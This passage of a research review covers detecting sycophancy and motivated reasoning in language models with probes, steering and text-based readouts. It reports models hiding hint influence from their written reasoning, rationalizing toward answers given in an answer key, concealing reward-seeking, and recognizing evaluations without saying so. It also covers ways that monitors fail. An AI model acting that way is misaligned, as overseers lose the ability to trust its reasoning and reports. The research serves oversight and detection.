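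The gains were smaller on other collections. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma's rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% and Llama's from 53.4% to 46.7%.

Genadi and colleagues found that the heads with accurate probes attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apologetic opening, while other heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. Steering the heads with accurate probes may therefore limit how much the objection influences the answer. They treat the attention patterns as a clue to the mechanism, not proof of it.

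### Borrowing a sceptic's direction

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, none of which had been fitted on sycophancy. The vectors came from another team, which had computed one for each of many roles by subtracting a model's activations as an ordinary assistant from its activations while playing the role. For comparison, Kelkar and colleagues fitted a targeted direction on about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

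The test used philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. The main measure was the log probability of the answer matching that opinion minus that of the alternative. On average, the three roles reduced this measure by 68% as much as the targeted direction did in Gemma, and by 98% as much in Qwen.

Counting the answers the models preferred gives a different ranking. In Gemma, the roles lowered the rate of agreement by an average of 9.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.9 for the targeted direction. In Qwen, they lowered it by 13.0 points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted direction. The judge vector changed Qwen's probabilities considerably but its rate of agreement by only 4.4 points.

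Qwen was also sensitive to steering in general. Ten random vectors of the same strength as the role vectors reduced the main measure by 0.76 on average (standard deviation 0.91), while the three role vectors reduced it by 1.70 to 2.27. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, so the evidence for a role-specific effect is stronger there.

Kelkar and colleagues checked whether scepticism made Qwen deny facts by giving it eight true and eight false claims. Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered with the sceptic vector, the judge vector or the targeted direction, and when not steered at all. The sceptic and judge vectors therefore did no harm in this check, but they had no advantage over targeted steering. An earlier keyword count had seemed to favour the role vectors, but it had marked some correct answers from the other conditions as evasive. With the devil's advocate vector,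 13 answers were clearly correct and three were unclear. Sixteen simple claims are too few to rule out a reduction in correct agreement like the one Buchan found.

The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the targeted direction, with cosines below 0.17 in magnitude, but plain cosines do not show that the two work through different mechanisms. The role names were also an unreliable guide to the effect of steering. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from both.

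### Why the findings differ

Other studies report much cleaner directions, some in small models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions on which the user had stated an opinion. They took the activation at the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and subtracted the activation at the letter of the answer that disagreed. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the questions, so the direction could not simply represent a letter.

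On 20 open-ended prompts, strong steering along this direction raised a judge's sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3 (8 billion). In OLMo 3 (7 billion), it rose only from 27 to 28. The team did not test whether steering left correct agreement unchanged. Training examples that scored high on the direction tended to be subjective and to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect tone.

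The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Parameters | Where the activation comes from | What the direction compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 4–70 billion | End of the reply | Each kind of agreement with all other replies |
| Baez and colleagues | 8 and 12 billion | End of the reply | Giving in with holding firm, across conversations |
| Yang and colleagues | 3–8 billion | The answer letter | Agreeing with disagreeing, same question |
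| Buchan | 8 billion | End of the prompt | Disagreeing with agreeing, across claims |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | 1 and 1.5 billion | End of the prompt | Giving in with holding firm, same question |

Model size is the difference with the most direct evidence. When Aamir and Bin Adil later made the same kind of comparison in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both directions had AUROCs above 0.70, so size probably explains part of the null result. It does not explain Buchan's finding, because Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two kinds of agreement in a Llama model of the same size. It also cannot explain how Yang and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter model, unless the kind of sycophancy or the method matters too.

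**The choice of layer** has been partly tested as an explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement share a direction in early layers and separate later, and Buchan's main results come from a layer a quarter of the way through the network. But steering halfway through was also unselective, and steering three-quarters of the way through had almost no effect. Aamir and Bin Adil searched every layer, so a poor choice of layer cannot explain their result.

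Token position is a plausible explanation that none of these studies tested directly. At the end of a reply, the model has processed both the user's claim and its own answer, so its activations can record whether the two match. At the end of the prompt, a probe has to predict an answer the model has not yet written. Baez and colleagues could identify most sycophantic replies from their words alone, so the task can be much easier once the reply exists. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared token positions, but only among the last few tokens of a reply, in one layer of one model. Recording activations before and after the answer in the same conversations, and adding a classifier that uses only the words, would distinguish predicting sycophancy from recognizing it in a finished reply.

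The contrast used to build a direction determines what it can distinguish. Buchan's direction mixes the two kinds of agreement partly because its construction pools them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses an even less specific contrast, subtracting activations for neutral prompts from activations for prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The resulting direction can represent the presence of a suggestion whether or not the model follows it. The researchers used a separate set of questions to decide whether to add or subtract the direction.

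A better contrast might have made Buchan's steering selective, but this is still conjecture. A direct test would take one model and a set of facts it reliably knows, and fit both the pooled direction and the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement. It would then steer with each direction on new topics, with users asserting both sides.

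## Reasoning towards a conclusion fixed in advance

Many chatbots write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can read this text for signs that the user has swayed the model, but it may contain none. Suppose a user asks which planet has more known moons, Saturn (A) or Jupiter (B), and adds that they favour B. A model that answers A when no view is offered now writes, without mentioning the user, that Jupiter is the largest planet, that its gravity must have captured the most moons, and that the answer is B. This is motivated reasoning, which is written reasoning in support of an answer fixed by something else.

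In two similar cases, the reader can see why the model favours an answer. If the model writes that it is unsure and that the user seems to know, it has openly accepted the user's hint, and the reader can judge whether that was a good reason. If the user asks for the best case for Jupiter, the user knows why the model's argument is one-sided.

A model may also leave out a hint without rationalizing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since a short text cannot describe everything that went into an answer. On multi-step questions, many of the explanations flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models.

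### How often models admit to following a hint

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, added misleading hints to exam questions from MMLU. They counted a model as influenced if the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set threshold. They then trained a linear probe to predict this influence from the activation at the last token of the hint, and used another model to check the written reasoning for an admission of relying on the hint.

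| Model | Influenced, according to the probe | Share of influenced cases that admit it | Credits the hint, but the probe finds no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 29% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.9% | 23% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 27% | 9.0% |

When the probe detected an influence in Llama or Gemma, the reasoning usually did not reveal it. The Qwen figures are less reliable because the probes' error rate on held-out examples, 9% to 17% across the study's tasks, is about as large as the share of Qwen cases that were influenced.

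Hong and colleagues also trained models with a reward for reasoning that matched the probe's reading. On the hint task, this mainly changed what the models reported, not how they reached their answers. Evidently, they could learn to mention an influence they had previously left out.

### Labelling cases with and without the hint

The most direct study of the activations behind such reasoning is by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four collections of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. If the model chooses A without a hint, the results might look like this:

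| Option hinted | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Aligned |
| B | B | Motivated |
| C | A | Resistant |
| D | A | Resistant |

Models seldom switched to an option other than the hinted one. Extra text in the prompt might change some answers by chance, but those changes would often be to unhinted options, so the hint probably caused most of the motivated cases.

The hints took three forms. A sycophancy hint attributed the answer to an expert, and a metadata hint put it in a tag that marked it as the correct choice. A consistency hint presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked the model to explain its reasoning. Consistency hints produced the most motivated cases and metadata hints the fewest. But asking a model to explain an answer it has already given is close to asking for a one-sided argument, so in some of the consistency cases the model may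 just have been doing what the user asked.

For the other two forms, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded any reasoning that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". In the remaining cases, the model rarely acknowledged the hint. The labels still do not show whether the model gave the hint some weight as evidence or invented an argument for it.

### A probe that compares examples

Mirtaheri and Belkin used a nonlinear probe called a Recursive Feature Machine. Instead of taking a weighted sum, it compares a new activation *x* with each training activation *x*′, using the similarity

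K(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−√((*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′)) / *L*).

The matrix *M* sets how much each direction counts, and *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The training procedure fits a predictor in which similar examples have the most influence, finds the directions along which the predictions change most, and gives those directions more weight in *M*. It repeats these steps ten times.

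This probe usually did better than a linear one, especially before the model had written any reasoning. For Llama, however, a linear probe did better once the reasoning was complete.

### Recovering the hint and detecting its influence

One task was to predict the hinted option from the activation at the last token of the reasoning. For Qwen and Gemma, accuracy was above 86% in every setting, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama was lower but still well above chance. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper, also found that the hinted option was predictable at the end of the reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B.

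In one layer of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU questions with expert hints was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint remains in the prompt and the model can refer back to it at later tokens, so the drop does not mean that the model lost the information. The emotion readings in Claude were similarly local.

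Recovery was also accurate when the model had rejected the hint. A model can therefore represent a hint without following it, so detecting the hint's influence is a separate task. To detect influence, the researchers trained probes to separate motivated cases from aligned ones, using only answers that matched the hint. Because every case contains a hint and a matching answer, the probes cannot use the presence of either to predict the label.

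Probes applied at the end of the reasoning had higher AUROCs than a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The difference was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor. On the harder task of picking out future motivated cases from all others, including resistant ones, these early probes had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

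The comparison favours the probes because each was trained on labelled examples with the same model, question collection and hint type as its test, while the monitor had only written instructions. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from the activations. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is also a small model, and a stronger one might detect more.

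### Hint, question or answer?

The probes could succeed without representing the hint's effect at all, because some questions are easier to influence than others. Suppose that half of a set of four-option questions are firm, so the model never changes its answer, and half are soft, so it always follows the hint. Hinting at each option in turn gives these counts per question:

| | Aligned | Motivated | Resistant |
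|---|---|---|---|
| Firm question | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Soft question | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A probe that detected only whether a question is soft would separate motivated from aligned cases with an AUROC of 0.75, and motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than any of the early probes achieved. Real questions do not divide so neatly, but the example shows that the early results could come from the model's uncertainty about the question. Comparing hinted versions of the same question would rule out this explanation, since they are all equally soft.

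The probe could also be partly detecting whether the answer is true. When a model usually answers correctly without a hint, most of its aligned answers are true and most of its motivated ones are false. The same problem arose in separating sycophantic from genuine agreement. Cases in which a hint moves the model from a wrong answer to the right one would be a useful test. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

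A probe that passed both controls would detect that the model's answer depended on the hint, but that dependence would not show a wish to please the user, especially when the hint is a metadata tag.

### Transfer between kinds of hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin do not report testing a probe on any question collection or hint type other than the one it was trained on. Some evidence on hint types comes from *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, a personal write-up whose author calls it extremely rushed and warns that it may overstate its results. It uses model outputs from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), in which all six kinds of hint pointed to the same wrong answer for a given question.

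In the main results, for OLMo-3.1-32B on difficult science questions, a linear probe applied at the end of the reasoning predicted whether a hint had changed the answer with an AUROC of 0.945. But that figure pools all six hint types, which differ greatly in strength. Reordering the options so that the wrong answer came first changed 11% of answers, while claiming unauthorised access to the answer key changed 82%. The published rates imply that a classifier given only the hint type would score about 0.75.

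Testing each type separately removes this advantage. Probes averaged 0.845 on the type they were trained on and 0.745 on other types. Transfer scores were generally between 0.8 and 0.9 among four types: a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, a metadata tag and the expectations of an automated grader. A probe trained on reordered options scored only 0.28 to 0.65 on the other types.

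The write-up interprets the shared part as a direction for persuasion by authority. It could also reflect uncertainty about the question or, because every hint was wrong, the falsity of the hinted answer. The write-up proposes testing for question difficulty by fitting a probe on prompts without hints, but reports no result.

Its probes also did not transfer between the points before and after the reasoning. In one layer, a probe fitted before the reasoning scored 0.749 there but 0.563 afterwards, while a probe fitted afterwards scored 0.938 there but 0.557 before. The early probes may therefore detect how easily a question can sway the model, while the later ones may detect how the model's answer turned out.

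How the probe compared with text monitors depended on how readily the monitor flagged answers as influenced by a hint. When a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning contained no mention of this, the probe detected the influence about 88% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku about 25%. Qwen 3.6 Plus detected nearly all such cases, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the answers that no hint had changed. On the smaller OLMo-3-7B and easier questions, Haiku did as well as the probe or slightly better.

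### Moving a model off a settled answer

A cue-following test by Hollinsworth and colleagues controls better for uncertainty. They kept an MMLU question only if the model gave the same answer in all 10 neutral runs, then told the model that the answer key marked a particular option. In the honest cases, that option was the model's usual answer, and the model gave it. In the deceptive cases, the key marked a different option, and the model argued for it without mentioning the key in its visible reply.

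Each honest case was paired with a deceptive one on the same question, so the probe can't tell them apart by the question's softness or the presence of a hint. Each model had between 197 and 601 such questions. The researchers removed the model's hidden reasoning, asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and filled in the reply "Yes", which was true in the honest cases and false in the deceptive ones. The probe's score was its reading with "Yes" minus its reading with "No".

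One question asked how the Middle and Upper Palaeolithic differ. Without a hint, Qwen3.5-397B always chose C, a greater variety of stone-tool traditions. When told that the answer key marked D as correct, it called C a very strong candidate in its hidden reasoning, but also wrote "I must align my reasoning with choice D". It then defended D in its visible reply by describing bone and antler tools. The probe scored this reply higher than any of the model's 197 honest replies.

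The most flexible probe was a small transformer that combined activations from six layers and many tokens. It was trained on a large collection of other falsehoods, most of which were evident from the conversation, so its success here is a form of transfer. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, its AUROC was close to 1. On these models and the larger models from two other families, it flagged 53% to 97% of the deceptive cases and at most 7% of the honest ones, using a threshold chosen on other data. The simpler probes, including the linear ones, flagged at most 42% of the deceptive cases. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the flexible probe flagged many honest cases.

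Asking the same Qwen models also separated the cases almost perfectly, as measured by the relative probabilities of "No" and "Yes" as the reply. A probe was therefore not the only way to get the information.

These controls leave one important difference between the pairs, which is that in the deceptive cases the model argues for an answer it would normally reject. The probe was trained to detect statements that a model takes to be false, so its success suggests that it detects disbelief in the answer. This does not show that the model separately represents having started from a conclusion, since a model could also start from a conclusion it believes.

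### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps behind one case of motivated reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. The researchers mapped which learned features influenced which others and found that the model had divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

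Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new answer. The model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested on a comparable problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a probe's score, because it identifies the steps and tests them by intervention. But it covers one hand-picked calculation, and the method could not explain why the model used the user's answer at all.

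A model can also settle on an answer before it starts reasoning when nobody has suggested one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and used difference in means to predict their final answers from activations just before the reasoning began. The predictions had AUROCs of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning was generally more useful.

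On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted Gemma 2 2B's own answers with an AUROC of 0.997, which it could not have done by detecting only the correct answer. With written reasoning, the model was right on only 77% of these questions, so a perfect detector of the correct answer would have reached an AUROC of about 0.77.

Steering the models along the direction while they wrote often reversed their answers, and more often than steering along random directions with equal strength. Some steered models wrote false premises that supported the new answer. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others wrote true premises and then a conclusion that did not follow from them.

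These results show that the direction can shape an argument as well as its conclusion, but not that the early activation had fixed the answer, because Cox and colleagues added the direction throughout the reasoning. An early answer can also change. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version reversed more than half of the correct answers to the anachronism questions in every model.

### Arguments without an answer key

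All of these experiments use questions with a few fixed answers, so researchers can detect a hint's effect from a changed letter, word or number. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use by studying contradictory answers without planting a hint, though its questions were still short and factual. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes gave contradictory "yes" answers to questions comparing two films' release dates, and wrote reasoning to support each one.

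Nobody has shown that the probes work on long, open-ended arguments such as policy briefs. A brief on the congestion charge may have no correct conclusion, and a user's preference might change which evidence it includes or how much doubt it expresses without reversing its verdict. Two briefs written without any hint of the user's preference may differ, so a single comparison cannot show what the preference changed. A probe applied at the last token might also miss a bias in the choice of evidence many paragraphs earlier.

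A suitable experiment would have a model write many briefs under each of four conditions: no stated preference, a user who favours the charge, a user who opposes it, and an open request for a one-sided case. Readers who did not know the condition would rate each brief's verdict and choice of evidence. Researchers would then test whether a probe could distinguish briefs swayed by a user from equally one-sided briefs written on request, and whether it still worked on briefs about the school vaccine rule.

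## Using stance readings as monitors

A monitor scores a model's replies while people use it, whereas a laboratory probe scores examples that researchers have prepared and labelled. The monitor therefore has to handle subjects nobody chose in advance, and each flag has consequences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, but warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

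A sycophancy monitor has to work on new topics and distinguish deference from warranted agreement. It should also catch cases that a second language model would miss if it only read the conversation. It needs a low false-alarm rate because most replies are probably not sycophantic.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, and that a probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. For 10,000 replies, the counts are:

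| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not sycophantic | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, a precision of about 27%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the general formula, which can be written as

precision = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *π* is the share of replies that are sycophantic, *D* is the share of those that the probe flags, and *F* is the share of other replies that it flags. Precision therefore depends on the pool of replies as well as on the probe. The paper treats *D* and *F* as the quantities that carry over from one pool to another. For stance probes even that is optimistic, because many of the probes described earlier lost accuracy on new topics or new kinds of example.

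The base rate can vary widely within one product. In the study of excessive praise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. A probe with the same *D* and *F* as above would have a precision of 93% on moral reasoning and 5% on chemistry. Benchmarks can make a probe look even more precise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users in 71.7% to 79.9% of benchmark cases. If all of that agreement counted as sycophantic, the probe's precision would be about 98%.

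*HALLMARK* (2026) calculated precision for real detectors, which were language models that check papers for invented citations. If 2% of citations were invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer invented citations but raised far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags would be correct. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of *D* to *F*. These figures imply a ratio of about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini, compared with 18 for the hypothetical probe.

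The invented probe is also better than many real stance probes. Researchers usually report AUROC, which does not directly give the share of cases a probe catches at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

*D* = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)),

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as before and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies this with 5% false alarms and a base rate of 2%.

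| AUROC | Sycophantic replies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 27% |

The probes that predicted motivated reasoning before it began had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82, so by this calculation they would catch between 14% and 36% of cases.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so developers should measure *D* directly at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. For example, when Hollinsworth and colleagues had the model Nemotron-3 Ultra score its own steps for sabotage, it gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of the innocent steps, so no threshold could keep false alarms down to 1% and still flag anything.

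### Trends, reviews and blocked replies

Low precision does little harm when tracking a trend. The hypothetical probe flags 6.7% of all replies, and would flag 8.4% if the sycophancy rate doubled to 4%. A developer who knows *D* and *F* can recover the true sycophancy rate by subtracting *F* from the flagged share and dividing by *D* − *F*.

This works only while *F* stays the same. Suppose a new version of the chatbot writes more warmly, which raises false alarms from 5% to 6.7%. The flagged share would again reach 8.4%, although sycophancy had not changed. To rule this out, people would have to label a random sample of replies from each version.

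A probe that raises many false alarms can also be useful for choosing which replies to review. About one in four flagged replies would be sycophantic, compared with one in fifty in a random sample. A reviewer who read only flagged replies would never see the 20 sycophantic ones that the probe missed, so reviewers also need to read some unflagged replies.

If the chatbot blocked flagged replies, however, it would withhold 490 acceptable ones to stop 180 sycophantic ones. Raising the precision to 90% without missing more sycophantic replies would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

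The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on how disruptive it is to act on a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests that in fraud detection, calling a customer back before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. It also suggests limiting checks to important decisions, which can raise the base rate. A chatbot developer might check only replies that follow a user's objection. If 20% of those replies were sycophantic, the invented probe's precision would be 82%.

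A flag can also trigger a second check that uses more compute. Suppose a language model with the same *D* and *F* reads the 670 flagged replies, and its errors are independent of the probe's. It would keep 162 of the correct flags and about 25 of the false ones, for a precision of 87%. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a warm but accurate reply could mislead both. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, reports that combining probes with classifiers reduced errors and greatly reduced the cost of monitoring for misuse. Whether the same holds for sycophancy depends on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes.

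### Which replies set off the alarm

Developers need to measure the false-alarm rate for warranted agreement separately, because an average rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,800 acceptable replies agree with a user who is right, and the rest take no position on the user's views. If all 490 false alarms fell on the agreeing replies, the rate for those replies would be 16%, compared with 5% overall. A developer who acted on the flags would then discourage warranted agreement, the same side effect that steering showed in two-sided evaluation.

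The labels used to fit a monitor can cause a similar problem. Persona vectors are directions meant to represent character traits, including sycophancy. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) evaluates sycophancy with a prompt based on the persona-vector protocol. The prompt defines a sycophantic reply as one that puts pleasing the user first "through excessive agreement, praise, and validation". A direction fitted to such labels could combine all three, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement had nearly perpendicular directions.

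Stance readings may also pick up personality. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for six broad personality traits in models of at most 3 billion parameters. The closest match was extraversion. These preliminary results rely on plain cosine similarities and are weak evidence, but they are a reason to test whether lively, honest replies raise the monitor's score.

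Such a vector might also miss quieter sycophancy. In the scheme Jain and colleagues used to define their three modes, the profile for approval-seeking includes liveliness. The profile for kindness instead combines gentleness, flexibility and dependence on others with low prudence.

Some monitors aim to predict a sycophantic reply before the model writes it, by reading the activation at the end of the prompt. As with the pooled hint types, tests of these monitors can overstate their accuracy if they mix different types of prompt. For example, three system prompts might discourage, permit and encourage sycophancy, with average sycophancy scores of 10, 50 and 90 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 within each type. A probe that recognised only the type of prompt would correlate at 0.91 with the scores overall, but it could not predict any of the variation within a type. It would be useless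 in a product where every conversation starts with the same system prompt. The correlation within one type of prompt is therefore a better guide to how a monitor would perform.

### The effect of the contrast prompt

Many probes get their direction from a pair of contrasting prompts, as the instructed-pairs deception probe did. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of pair matters. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, factual statements, layer and tokens. Some prompt pairs targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. Others changed only the phrasing of the request for honesty or dishonesty.

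The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers in Gemma. Including a layer near the start of the network might have increased the share explained by layer.

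With the default pair, which has the model pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, the average AUROC over ten test collections was 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate examples, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each collection in hindsight gave 0.797. Because luck can inflate a score chosen in hindsight, Natarajan and colleagues also chose a pair on half of each collection and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

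They also generated 16 collections, each featuring one known kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of them but ranked among the top three in only 8, so knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, but not reliably.

The largest gain came on a set of lies told under pressure, where a pair of contrast prompts about pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Of the ten collections, this one may be the closest to sycophancy, since a user's expectations can also put pressure on a model. But at a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.697 would catch only about 18% of the lies. Probes trained on part of each test collection reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations evidently contained cues that separated lies from honest replies within a collection. The contrast prompts recovered only some of those cues.

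Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The variance figures do not establish this, because changing a prompt can also change the role and tone it suggests. In one of their examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, while a probe based on outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to whether an answer suits the role. This resembles the confusion with obedience in the lie-detector stress tests.

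The same choice arises for sycophancy. Prompts that ask a model to agree with the user, to flatter them or to avoid upsetting them could each give a different direction, and a developer would have to compare these directions on the kind of reply they are concerned about. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model that sincerely holds a slanted view may show no sign of inner conflict, and this applies with any of these prompts.

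### Fixed and refitted probes

In September 2026, after the experiment with allies and rivals, Jayabahu published advice on evaluating truth probes. Jayabahu first recommends fitting a probe on both truthful and deceptive cases, so that the truth and the expected answer do not always coincide. For sycophancy, that means including users who are right and users who are wrong. Labelled examples of hidden deception may be hard to obtain, but a developer can create tests for sycophancy by having users assert known falsehoods.

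Jayabahu also recommends applying one unchanged probe to all the conditions being compared, and reporting its scores beside those of refitted probes. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of a system prompt, probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, which made it look as if some prompts had reversed how the model represents truth. A single probe fitted on another version scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one version, the refitted and unchanged probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. A developer who refitted a sycophancy probe after every model update could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

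However, an unchanged probe can fail when the task changes or the model is trained further. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on prompts that stated the secret bit fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to work the bit out by comparing two quantities. Probes refitted for that task reached 1.000. Jayabahu also cites a study of four models in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their original domain fell to 0.376 after further reinforcement learning, although the training never rewarded the models for evading the probes. Probes therefore need to be checked again after any substantial training.

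Another recommendation is to report a model's behaviour separately for each true answer. Two models in the experiment each gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth was, which made them seem to lie to rivals about half the time. An overall rate of agreement with users can mislead in the same way. If most users are right, a model that always agrees with them may have a similar rate to one that agrees only when they are right.

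### Readouts in words

A probe gives a number for a property chosen in advance. Other tools describe an activation in words, so they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this for Claude. The first model writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

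Both models start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries written by Claude. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The finished pairs for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The training does not directly reward true descriptions, and many descriptions contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. These checks cover only claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the text, and claims about the model's motives are harder to check.

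One experiment tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal an influence that the model leaves out of its reply. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations and steered the model with the difference, after which the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that the descriptions identified something that affected the answer. The behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it reliably through Claude's public interface.

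In the most systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 treats a conversation as an evaluation. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged it if any description indicated awareness of being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering the model towards or away from this suspicion changed the readings as expected.

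The monitors flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions. Both were false alarms triggered by the topic, which was designing evaluations. A monitor for sycophancy could similarly flag a conversation just because it is about flattery.

Flagging a transcript on any one of 50 descriptions also magnifies rare errors. If one description in a thousand were wrong, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. Sampling only 50 tokens can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, its written replies revealed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, because the sampled tokens were a small part of a long reply. The team recommends using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

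The model that writes the descriptions can also add inferences of its own. If an activation encodes a user's false claim and a friendly reply, the model might write that the assistant wants to please the user, whether or not the activation encodes that motive. A linear probe has less capacity to make such inferences, though it can still respond to the wrong property.

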